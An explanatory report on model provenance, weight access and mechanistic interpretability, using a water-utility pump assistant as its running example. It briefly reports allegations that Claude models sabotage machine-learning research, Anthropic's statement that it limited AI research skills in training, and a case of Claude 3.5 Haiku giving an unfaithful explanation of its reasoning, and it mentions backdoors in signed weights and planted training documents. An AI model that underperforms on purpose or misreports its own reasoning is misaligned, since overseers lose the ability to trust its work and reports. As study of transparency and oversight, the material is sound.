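Suppose a water utility buys an assistant that reads maintenance logs and suggests which pumps to inspect. A large AI company pretrained the model inside it, meaning it trained the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. The company knows which texts it collected, which of them it filtered out, which trial versions it discarded and what went wrong in its tests. It typically publishes the finished weights with a description and keeps most of the rest to itself.

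A second company fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller collection, such as pump manuals and customers' repair records. This changes the weights, but the new weights don't show which examples changed them. The repair records may be confidential, so the company does not publish them. It also may not repeat the first company's tests, and the old results are from before the fine-tuning.

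A third developer merges the result with another fine-tuned model by averaging their weights. For the inputs 4 and 1, the unit described earlier, with weights 0.5 and −1, passes on 1. If the same unit in the other model has weights 0.3 and −1.4, it passes on 0. The merged unit has weights 0.4 and −1.2 and passes on 0.4. Test results for the parents therefore may not hold for the merged model, and nobody can work out the parents' weights from the averages alone.

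The same developer then compresses the model to run on a cheaper computer, for instance by rounding each weight in a group to one of 16 values. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, but it can differ on rare inputs that nobody tested.

Finally, a vendor packages the model in a product, adding standing instructions that the user never sees, a filter for unwanted answers and a connection to the utility's database. The contract may list the product and its version but not the model. Even a helpful vendor may not know who trained the two parent models, or on what data.

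### Three degrees of access

Many operators can use a model only through a vendor's interface, while the weights stay on the vendor's computers. Others have the weights but not the training data, as is usual with downloaded models. A few developers publish everything, including the training data, the code and a record of the changes.

| What the operator has | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
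|---|---|---|
| An interface | Does the model miss any pump failures in our old logs? | Is this still the model we tested last month? |
| The weights | Has the file changed since we tested it? | Did the training data include the logs we used as a test? |
| The weights, training data and records | Which training documents mention our type of pump? | Is there any input that would make it recommend shutting down every pump? |

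One of Sandia's mission questions is whether the product has a remote kill switch. A model behind an interface does, because the vendor can cut off access. The vendor can also change the weights, the hidden instructions or the filter between two queries without telling the customer. An operator that holds the weights can keep one version, run it without a network connection, repeat a test as often as it likes and record the activations. If it also had the training data, it could check the data for planted documents or, if it could afford to, retrain the model without a suspicious collection and compare the two versions.

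A dispute from November 2026 shows how little customers can find out through an interface. Pietro Schirano, reportedly a former contract engineer at Anthropic, wrote that the company's Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but had limited some AI research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2. A customer sees the same poor answer whether the company weakened the model in training, interfered with the reply, or did neither and the model made a mistake. Customers with the weights could have ruled out interference with the reply by running the model themselves, but they would have needed the training records to confirm what Anthropic had limited.

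The US government is seeking more access to AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing program. What the agency can learn about a model will depend on whether the company provides only an interface or also the weights or training records.

### What model repositories record

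Hugging Face is the main public site where developers share models. Its users created about 100,000 model entries in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. A model's main documentation is its model card, a page where the publisher can describe the training data, intended use and known limitations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on the site had a card, and that the median card was about 238 words long.

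Many cards do not identify the model's parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a test in which a program has to name the base model another model descends from. A simple program that only searched the card's text for model names found the right one in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. The test's builders had removed each card's structured header, which may also name the base model, so the site's records are somewhat better than this figure suggests. But the test could include only models whose parent somebody had recorded somewhere.

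Even a correct name for the parent model helps only while that model is still available. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a study of such family trees, had to exclude models that had no configuration file, had a private page or had been deleted by their publisher.

In the broadest measurement, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an existing tool to generate an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Like an SBOM, an AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components, but it also covers the base model, datasets, license and known limitations. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69.

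That average makes the documentation look better than it is. Every list received 20 points for required fields such as its own format version and serial number, which don't describe the model. The average list received about 6 of the 30 points available for information from the model card. About 39% of the lists named a dataset, 25% gave any training settings, and only 211 of the 97,940 had a real description instead of placeholder text. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Nearly every list had the same two of five general fields filled in, which suggests that the tool misses the other three even when the publisher supplied the information.

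These studies measure how often information is missing, not how often it is wrong. A program can detect that a card names a dataset, but not whether the developer used that dataset or used others as well. There is therefore no good estimate of how many operators rely on a false record.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets operators detect later changes to a record. The publisher computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole file of weights. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. The publisher then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

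Fine-tuning or compressing the model produces a different file, so the old signature no longer matches. Whoever made the change has to sign the new file and record which file it came from. A provenance record is a chain of such statements, for example that the file with hash C was made from the file with hash A and the dataset with hash B, using a certain training program.

Erfan and colleagues describe several tools that create these records. During training, AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials listing the datasets, software environment and hashes. Atlas uses protected areas of a processor so that someone who controls the computer cannot easily falsify the record. AICert ties the training settings and data hashes to a proof from the hardware. These tools must be in place during training, so they cannot supply reliable records for most of the nearly 3 million models already on Hugging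 Face.

If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a popular base model, the utility could use a complete chain to look up whether its pump assistant descends from that model, as operators with an SBOM could check their software for Log4j. But the chain would not show whether the flaw had survived fine-tuning, merging and compression, so the utility would still have to test the assistant.

A provenance record does not predict behavior either. A hash of a dataset proves which documents the developer used, but not what the model learned from them. Signed weights can contain a backdoor, as the signed SolarWinds update did. In DARPA's *AI Forge* program, researchers should help operators answer questions including what exactly is running and what has changed since the last version. Signatures can identify what is running and show that a file has changed, but they can't show how the model's behavior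 has changed.

### The Pentagon's demand for rapid replacement

The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 9 (Department of War, 2026) directs the department's AI office to arrange for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Systems must allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles to rapid fielding. It says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not do what its users intend.

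One reason for this policy is that a newer model may make fewer mistakes, and another is that an adversary may already have it. The memorandum also requires managers to obtain interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its own components without the main contractor's help. This addresses a problem that the F-35 program failed to solve.

But such documentation describes how to plug a model in, not how its developer trained it. The unclassified text contains no request for vendors to supply training data, ancestry records or lists of known failures. The operator would have to assess the model without them in at most 30 days, though even its developer cannot fully explain it. By the time a three-month evaluation was finished, the troops would often have stopped using the model.

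Replacing a model can be slow. Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Olson (2026) wrote in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the model was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months.

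### Claude, Maven and the strike on Minab

One of those systems was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intelligence records and other data to help military staff choose targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. That day missiles also hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike, but President Trump initially blamed Iran, and the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

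Published accounts disagree about what Claude did in Maven. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that links Maven's other components and does not recommend targets directly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarizes documents. A source close to Anthropic said the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*. Some of these accounts may be compatible, because a summary that omits a detail can influence the choice of a target even if Claude writes no list.

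Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. He added that the use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region and declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

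Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that the causes were bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. The military's databases still listed the site as a base, although a wall had separated the school from it by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, the officials said, though it is unclear why (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that look for such inconsistencies. Former military officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the human analysts, not AI.

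All of these accounts are consistent with an outdated record as the main cause, and nobody has published evidence that Claude or any other model malfunctioned. If the officials are right, though, some users did not understand the system, since they relied on a check it did not perform. They could have discovered this without access to any weights by entering a few records known to be outdated and seeing whether Maven raised a warning.

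The military may not even know when a model was involved. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped find them. One strike killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson first told reporters there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Keeping a record of AI use is feasible, since the US agency that analyzes satellite imagery has a standard notice for intelligence products generated by AI.

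### What is new compared with conventional software

Many of these problems resemble those with older software. A model's training data can stay with its developer, just as source code can stay with a contractor. A chain of base models can be as hard to trace as 30 levels of software components, and developers release new versions faster than anyone can review them. Better contracts would help with each of these problems.

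An operator cannot obtain by contract an explanation that the developer does not have. The programmer who set an alarm limit to 120 could once have told the operator why. An AI company can tell an operator which data it used and how it trained the model, but it usually cannot explain why the model recommends inspecting pump 7.

A model's ancestors are also harder to separate than a program's components. Log4j remains a distinct set of functions inside a program, so an engineer can find and replace it. Ordinary fine-tuning and merging change weights throughout the network, so the utility cannot remove one parent model from its pump assistant and keep the other. Some fine-tuning methods do keep their changes in a separate file, which an operator can remove.

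The operator of a general-purpose model lacks information about how it was trained, and the developer lacks information about how it is used. The buyer and the manufacturer of an engine controller both know that it controls an engine, but a language model's users decide what it is for after delivery and may give it a new task every day. Anthropic knows far more than the Pentagon about how it trained Claude, but its CEO could not say what the Pentagon had used Claude for in Minab. A developer that does not know the task cannot test the model for it or warn the operator that the model is unsuitable.

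## Are model weights like a compiled binary?

Engineers have decades of experience with binaries, and some of it could carry over to neural networks if weights are similar enough to machine code. Chris Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that the similarity is deep. He is a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by the computation inside it.

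### Weights as a program

Olah compares the weights to the binary, the network's layout to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A neuron (one of the units described earlier) or a combination of neurons corresponds to a variable, such as the speed in `check_speed`.

The comparison suggests how people could understand a system with too many possible inputs to test. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying tiny networks, or a large network's behavior near one input. Reverse engineers solve it by reading the code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the program could do. The 13 bytes of `check_speed` determine its response to more than 4 billion possible speeds. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behavior, although a much longer one.

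To read a program, however, an analyst has to know what its variables mean. Olah's example is the line `y = x + 5`, which is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. The same is true of a weight of −1 between two neurons in the water utility's pump assistant. If an analyst finds that the first neuron responds to mentions of a recent repair and the second to signs of a failing pump, the weight makes sense, because a recently repaired pump is less likely to be failing.

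For Olah, finding meaningful variables is therefore arguably the central task. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but Olah finds it "terrifying" to imagine one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables. Even with good variables, Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

### Where the comparison holds

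| | A binary | A trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Source | People wrote it, even if it is now lost | Nobody wrote a readable version of the weights |
| Translation | A compiler followed known rules | Training shifted the weights to reduce errors |
| Instructions | Distinct operations with documented effects | Mostly multiplications and additions, often billions of them |
| Variables | Usually one value in one place | One property may involve many neurons, and one neuron many properties |
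| Internal values | An analyst needs a debugger or simulator to see them | Anyone with the weights can read them, change them and rerun the network |
| Amount of computation | A loop can run forever | Fixed in advance for each step of a standard network |

The binary has the advantage in the first four rows. Because compilers follow known rules, an analyst who sees `jle` can infer that the program is comparing signed numbers, but no such rule connects a weight's size to its meaning. The hobbyists can also confirm their reconstruction of a game by recompiling it and comparing the bytes with the original, while analysts of a network can't confirm an explanation this way.

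A network's internal values are easier to access than a binary's. Firmware can be hard to run outside its device, but a language model needs only text as input. Suppose an analyst thinks a certain neuron makes the assistant recommend inspecting pump 7. The analyst can set that neuron's activation to zero, run the same log through the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. An operator that reaches the model only through a vendor's interface can't do this.

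Analysis is also easier because a standard language model passes its input through the same number of layers for each token, or piece of text, that it writes. The computation for one token therefore always finishes, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a complete answer to a question about it. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens, so checking them all is impossible in practice. Also, only the computation for a single token is guaranteed to finish. A model that keeps reading its own output and using tools can continue indefinitely, like an ordinary program with a loop.

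### Decompilers for neural networks

Some binaries contain neural networks. To run a network on a small device, such as a camera or a motor controller, engineers may use a compiler that turns the network's layout and weights into machine code. An operator with only the device's firmware may not know what kind of network is inside.

DnD, a tool that researchers at Purdue University published in 2022, recovers such networks. It uses symbolic execution to work out the formula that each part of the code computes. If a loop multiplies a list of inputs by a list of stored numbers and adds the results, DnD matches this formula to its template for a standard type of layer. It then reads the stored numbers, which are the weights, and determines how the layers connect. In the researchers' tests, DnD perfectly recovered several networks from binaries that two compilers produced for three types of processor.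 It also extracted networks from the firmware of real microcontrollers.

BTD, published in 2023 by a group led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, handles binaries for PC processors. It identifies each layer's type with a trained classifier, runs the program to see how data flows between layers, and uses symbolic execution to find the sizes and weights. BTD recovered image-recognition networks with millions of weights, which were identical or nearly identical to the originals. The researchers could compile the recovered networks into new programs that behaved the same way.

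These results are far better than those of ordinary decompilers on whole programs, partly because networks consist of a few standard operations, so the tools can look for known patterns. The tests don't show how well the tools would work on unusual layers or on large language models, which companies usually distribute as files of weights anyway.

Even perfect recovery of this kind doesn't explain the network. If the device contains the unit with weights 0.5 and −1, the tool returns those weights and shows which other units that unit connects to. The operator can then test the network outside the device or compare it with a published model. In Olah's terms, though, the operator has recovered the binary and still has to find the variables. The developer has the same numbers and may not know what they mean either.

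### Superposition

The variables would be easiest to find if each neuron represented one feature, meaning a property of the input. Olah expects this to happen often, because the network applies certain operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. Similarly, processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, so programmers tend to keep one value in a byte instead of scattering its bits across memory.

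But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

Suppose the pump assistant has to represent three features with two neurons. Feature A is a leak, B is a lightning strike and C is a billing dispute. We can draw the two activations as a point on a plane and give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

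- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a leak is the only feature in a log, the first neuron's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the results. For A, this correctly gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. For B, it gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although there is no lightning in the log. This error, called interference, equals the cosine of 120 degrees, the angle between the arrows for A and B. The reading for C is also −0.5. If the later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the final readings are 1, 0 and 0, which removes the interference.

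The method begins to fail when several features are present, because their arrows add up:

| What the log mentions | Activations | Readings for A, B and C | After replacing negatives with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak | 1 and 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A leak and a lightning strike | 0.5 and 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a log mentions two of the features, both appear at half strength. When it mentions all three, the arrows cancel out, and the network can't distinguish the log from one that mentions none. But if each feature occurs independently in one log out of 100, only about 3 logs out of 10,000 contain two or more. As *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains, a network can avoid losing performance if its features are rarely active.

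Packing more concepts into the same neurons can also produce false readings. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a very small network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network represented more than 30 of them.

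Superposition would make a network much harder to read. In the pump example, an analyst who looks only at the first neuron sees it respond to leaks, lightning strikes and billing disputes, and can't tell that the neuron is part of an orderly arrangement. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate activations into a longer list of features.

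A single feature is also hard to define. Olah wants a definition that includes a car detector but excludes a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture. Olah says a satisfying one is surprisingly hard to find. A review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive".

### Are individual neurons readable after all?

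By early 2026 some researchers were questioning the move away from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from a language model's own neurons could involve as few parts as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. If the car feature were in superposition, a later layer would have to read it from that combination of neurons, as in the pump example. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads it that way.

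Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. In smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If superposition had made the original's neurons hard to interpret, the smaller versions should have combined unrelated things in one neuron because they had less space.

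For language models, Cammarata examined a sample of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

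Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations an analyst includes and on what counts as one job. Counting poles separately also makes a network look cleaner. In the pump example, the second neuron is positive only for lightning strikes and negative only for billing disputes, so each of its poles has one job. The first neuron's positive pole responds only to leaks. Three of the four poles would therefore count as clean, even though the features are in superposition.

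Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what they do. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

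They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron, which worsened the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions work best for strong activations. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

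*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examined what each neuron adds to the model's output, not only what activates it. Each layer of a language model adds to the values in a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. A neuron always adds the same pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap translated these patterns into words with a technique called the J-lens, then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers.

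One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it added "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it only looks polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

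The two studies measured different things, so this figure does not directly confirm Cammarata's 90%. A neuron could add one concept at one time and an unrelated one at another without ever adding both at once. The Anthropic result also depends on the J-lens, which averages over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions add noise to the average, and they have developed an improved version of the J-lens.

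### What remains in dispute

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream also needs more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, the neurons could be readable while the signals between them still overlap.

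Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't mean that anyone can read the whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's measurements of sparsity all come from one model, and applies the same limit, a 2.9% rise in error, to 23 open models. Larger models in each family needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000 of its roughly 1.3 million. Nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to check one token, even if every description were correct. Explaining one particular decision may take far fewer neurons, because this test required the model to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before.

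Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update. These reactions came before the two November studies, whose experiments answer part of Potts's objection. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as a reader can know most of the words in a book without following its argument.

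Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is also unknown whether the findings apply to AI companies' unpublished designs.

### Networks with a known answer

The neuron debate is hard to settle because nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, creates networks for which the right explanation is known. It turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

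One such program reports what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "x a x x", it should output 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Tracr first creates an activation that is 1 for each x and 0 for any other letter. It then sets the weights of a transformer's attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, so that each position averages this activation over itself and all earlier positions. At the third letter, the average of 1, 0 and 1 is 2/3.

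The comparison with a binary is almost exact here, because these weights have a source program and a compiler with known rules. Researchers can give an interpretability tool the network but not the program, then check the tool's explanation against the program. The program would show, for example, that the tool is wrong if it reports that the first activation tracks the letter's position in the text.

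Tracr's networks are much tidier than trained ones, since the compiler gives each variable its own place in the activations. To make them more realistic, the researchers also trained compressed versions in which variables have to share space, so they could study superposition in a network whose original program they knew. But the programs are still small and devised by people, such as counting, sorting and checking parentheses. A tool that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable on a large language model, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a computation no person would have written.

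## Can the computation inside a model be read out?

Researchers have almost completely recovered the algorithm inside one small trained network. The network adds numbers the way hours add on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 at 113. They gave it the right answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs but no method for adding. After long training, it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

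### Adding by rotation

The network represents numbers as angles. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network never computes the angle itself. It stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

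```
cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y
```

For 9 and 5, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer a score. If the answer has the angle z, its score is:

```
cos(x + y) · cos z + sin(x + y) · sin z = cos(x + y − z)
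```

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when z is the angle of the correct sum. In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbor 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers around one circle, neighboring answers would get almost the same score, so the network uses five circles. On one circle, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a full turn apart, and on another they are 35/113 of a turn apart. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 on the first but −0.99 on the second. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five circles, so it has the highest total.

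Nanda and colleagues confirmed this explanation by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the error significantly, while removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%. They also found a formula for each of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with values from the formulas raised the error by only 3% and did not affect accuracy.

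The network first memorized the training pairs and failed on the others, until its test scores rose suddenly after about 10,000 passes through the data. The explanation also showed that the rotation algorithm had begun to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place well before the scores rose.

An operator would not need such an analysis for a network this small, since a computer can test all 12,769 pairs almost instantly. The result matters because it showed that training can produce an algorithm people can write down and check. However, the analysis took a lot of manual work and may not apply to another network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums. In February 2026, researchers were still working out why training leads to these circles (*On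 the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026).

### Probes

Researchers studying a large language model usually start with a narrower goal, such as finding out whether a certain piece of information is present in it. Suppose the water utility has the weights of its pump assistant and wants to know whether the model registers that a pump was recently repaired. An engineer labels a few hundred logs "repaired" or "not repaired", runs the model on them, and records the activations in one layer. The engineer then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from these activations. If the probe labels new logs correctly, the layer contains the information.

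But the assistant may never use that information. The probe may also have detected something else, such as the length of the log, if logs of repaired pumps tend to be longer. And because someone has to supply the labels, a probe can find only properties that someone thought to look for.

Searching the model's neurons for one that responds to the property requires no labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this for harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected generally detected such text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

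### Activation patching

To find out whether the assistant uses the information, the engineer can write two logs that differ only in the date of the last repair. The engineer runs the model on both, then runs it on the second log again while replacing one activation with its value from the first. If the recommendation changes, that activation influences it. Repeating this for every layer and position in the text shows where the repair date affects the recommendation.

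Activation patching shows where a model handles information but not what it computes there. The result holds only for the logs the engineer tried. A part of the network can appear unimportant because another part takes over when the first one fails. Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probing and patching start from a property the engineer chose. A sparse autoencoder is instead meant to list all the features in a set of activations. In the earlier example, two neurons represented leaks, lightning strikes and billing disputes. Given the activations −0.5 and 0.87, a good autoencoder would return 1 for lightning and 0 for the other two.

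Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from a large amount of text. It learns to rebuild the original activations from its list of features while using as few features as possible each time, which makes accurate rebuilding harder. After training, a person or another model labels each feature by reading passages in which it is active, and the label may be wrong. The autoencoder may also split one concept into several features or lose some of the information in the original activations.

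A list of features does not explain how the network computes one from another. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored using a tool called a transcoder to trace these steps. They pointed out that a typical autoencoder feature combines a very large number of neurons, each of which transforms its input separately, so tracing a computation through them produces a circuit too large to read. A circuit is the set of connected parts that carry out one behavior. A transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, using many features of which only a few are active at a time. It can replace the layer and is easier to read, but it may compute the same output in a different way.

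### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic used transcoders to trace how a commercial model produced individual answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a transcoder with 30 million features, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones. They then ran the model on a single prompt and calculated how much each active feature added to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. The result is an attribution graph, which connects the words of the prompt to the answer through these features. It includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Because the full graph can have millions of connections, software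 removes the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behavior explained by 20%. Finally, a person groups related features and names the groups.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

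Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers differently from the small network. For 36 + 59, some features encode the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Others encode the approximate size of the sum, and together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as several rules of thumb "rather than a coherent procedural program". An explanation of how a large model does even simple arithmetic may therefore be a list of partial rules with no neat formula behind them.

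If an operator asks a model to explain itself, the explanation may be false. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually see the overall picture within one to two hours, though confirming it can take longer.

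When the substitute replaced all the neurons in a smaller research model, it predicted the same next token as the original for only 50% of prompts, in a test that left out easy cases. Researchers can correct these errors for a particular prompt by adding error nodes, but then part of the explanation is made of nodes that nobody can interpret. In one example graph, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output through features all the way back to the prompt.

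The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show which information moved from one word to another but not why. When an assistant has to pick the relevant line from a long maintenance log, the step the graphs leave unexplained may be the most important one.

A graph can predict the right answer and still misrepresent how the model computed it. In a small logical network whose true computation the researchers knew, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows that this type of transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. Training the transcoder to keep few features active, as is usual, can encourage this error.

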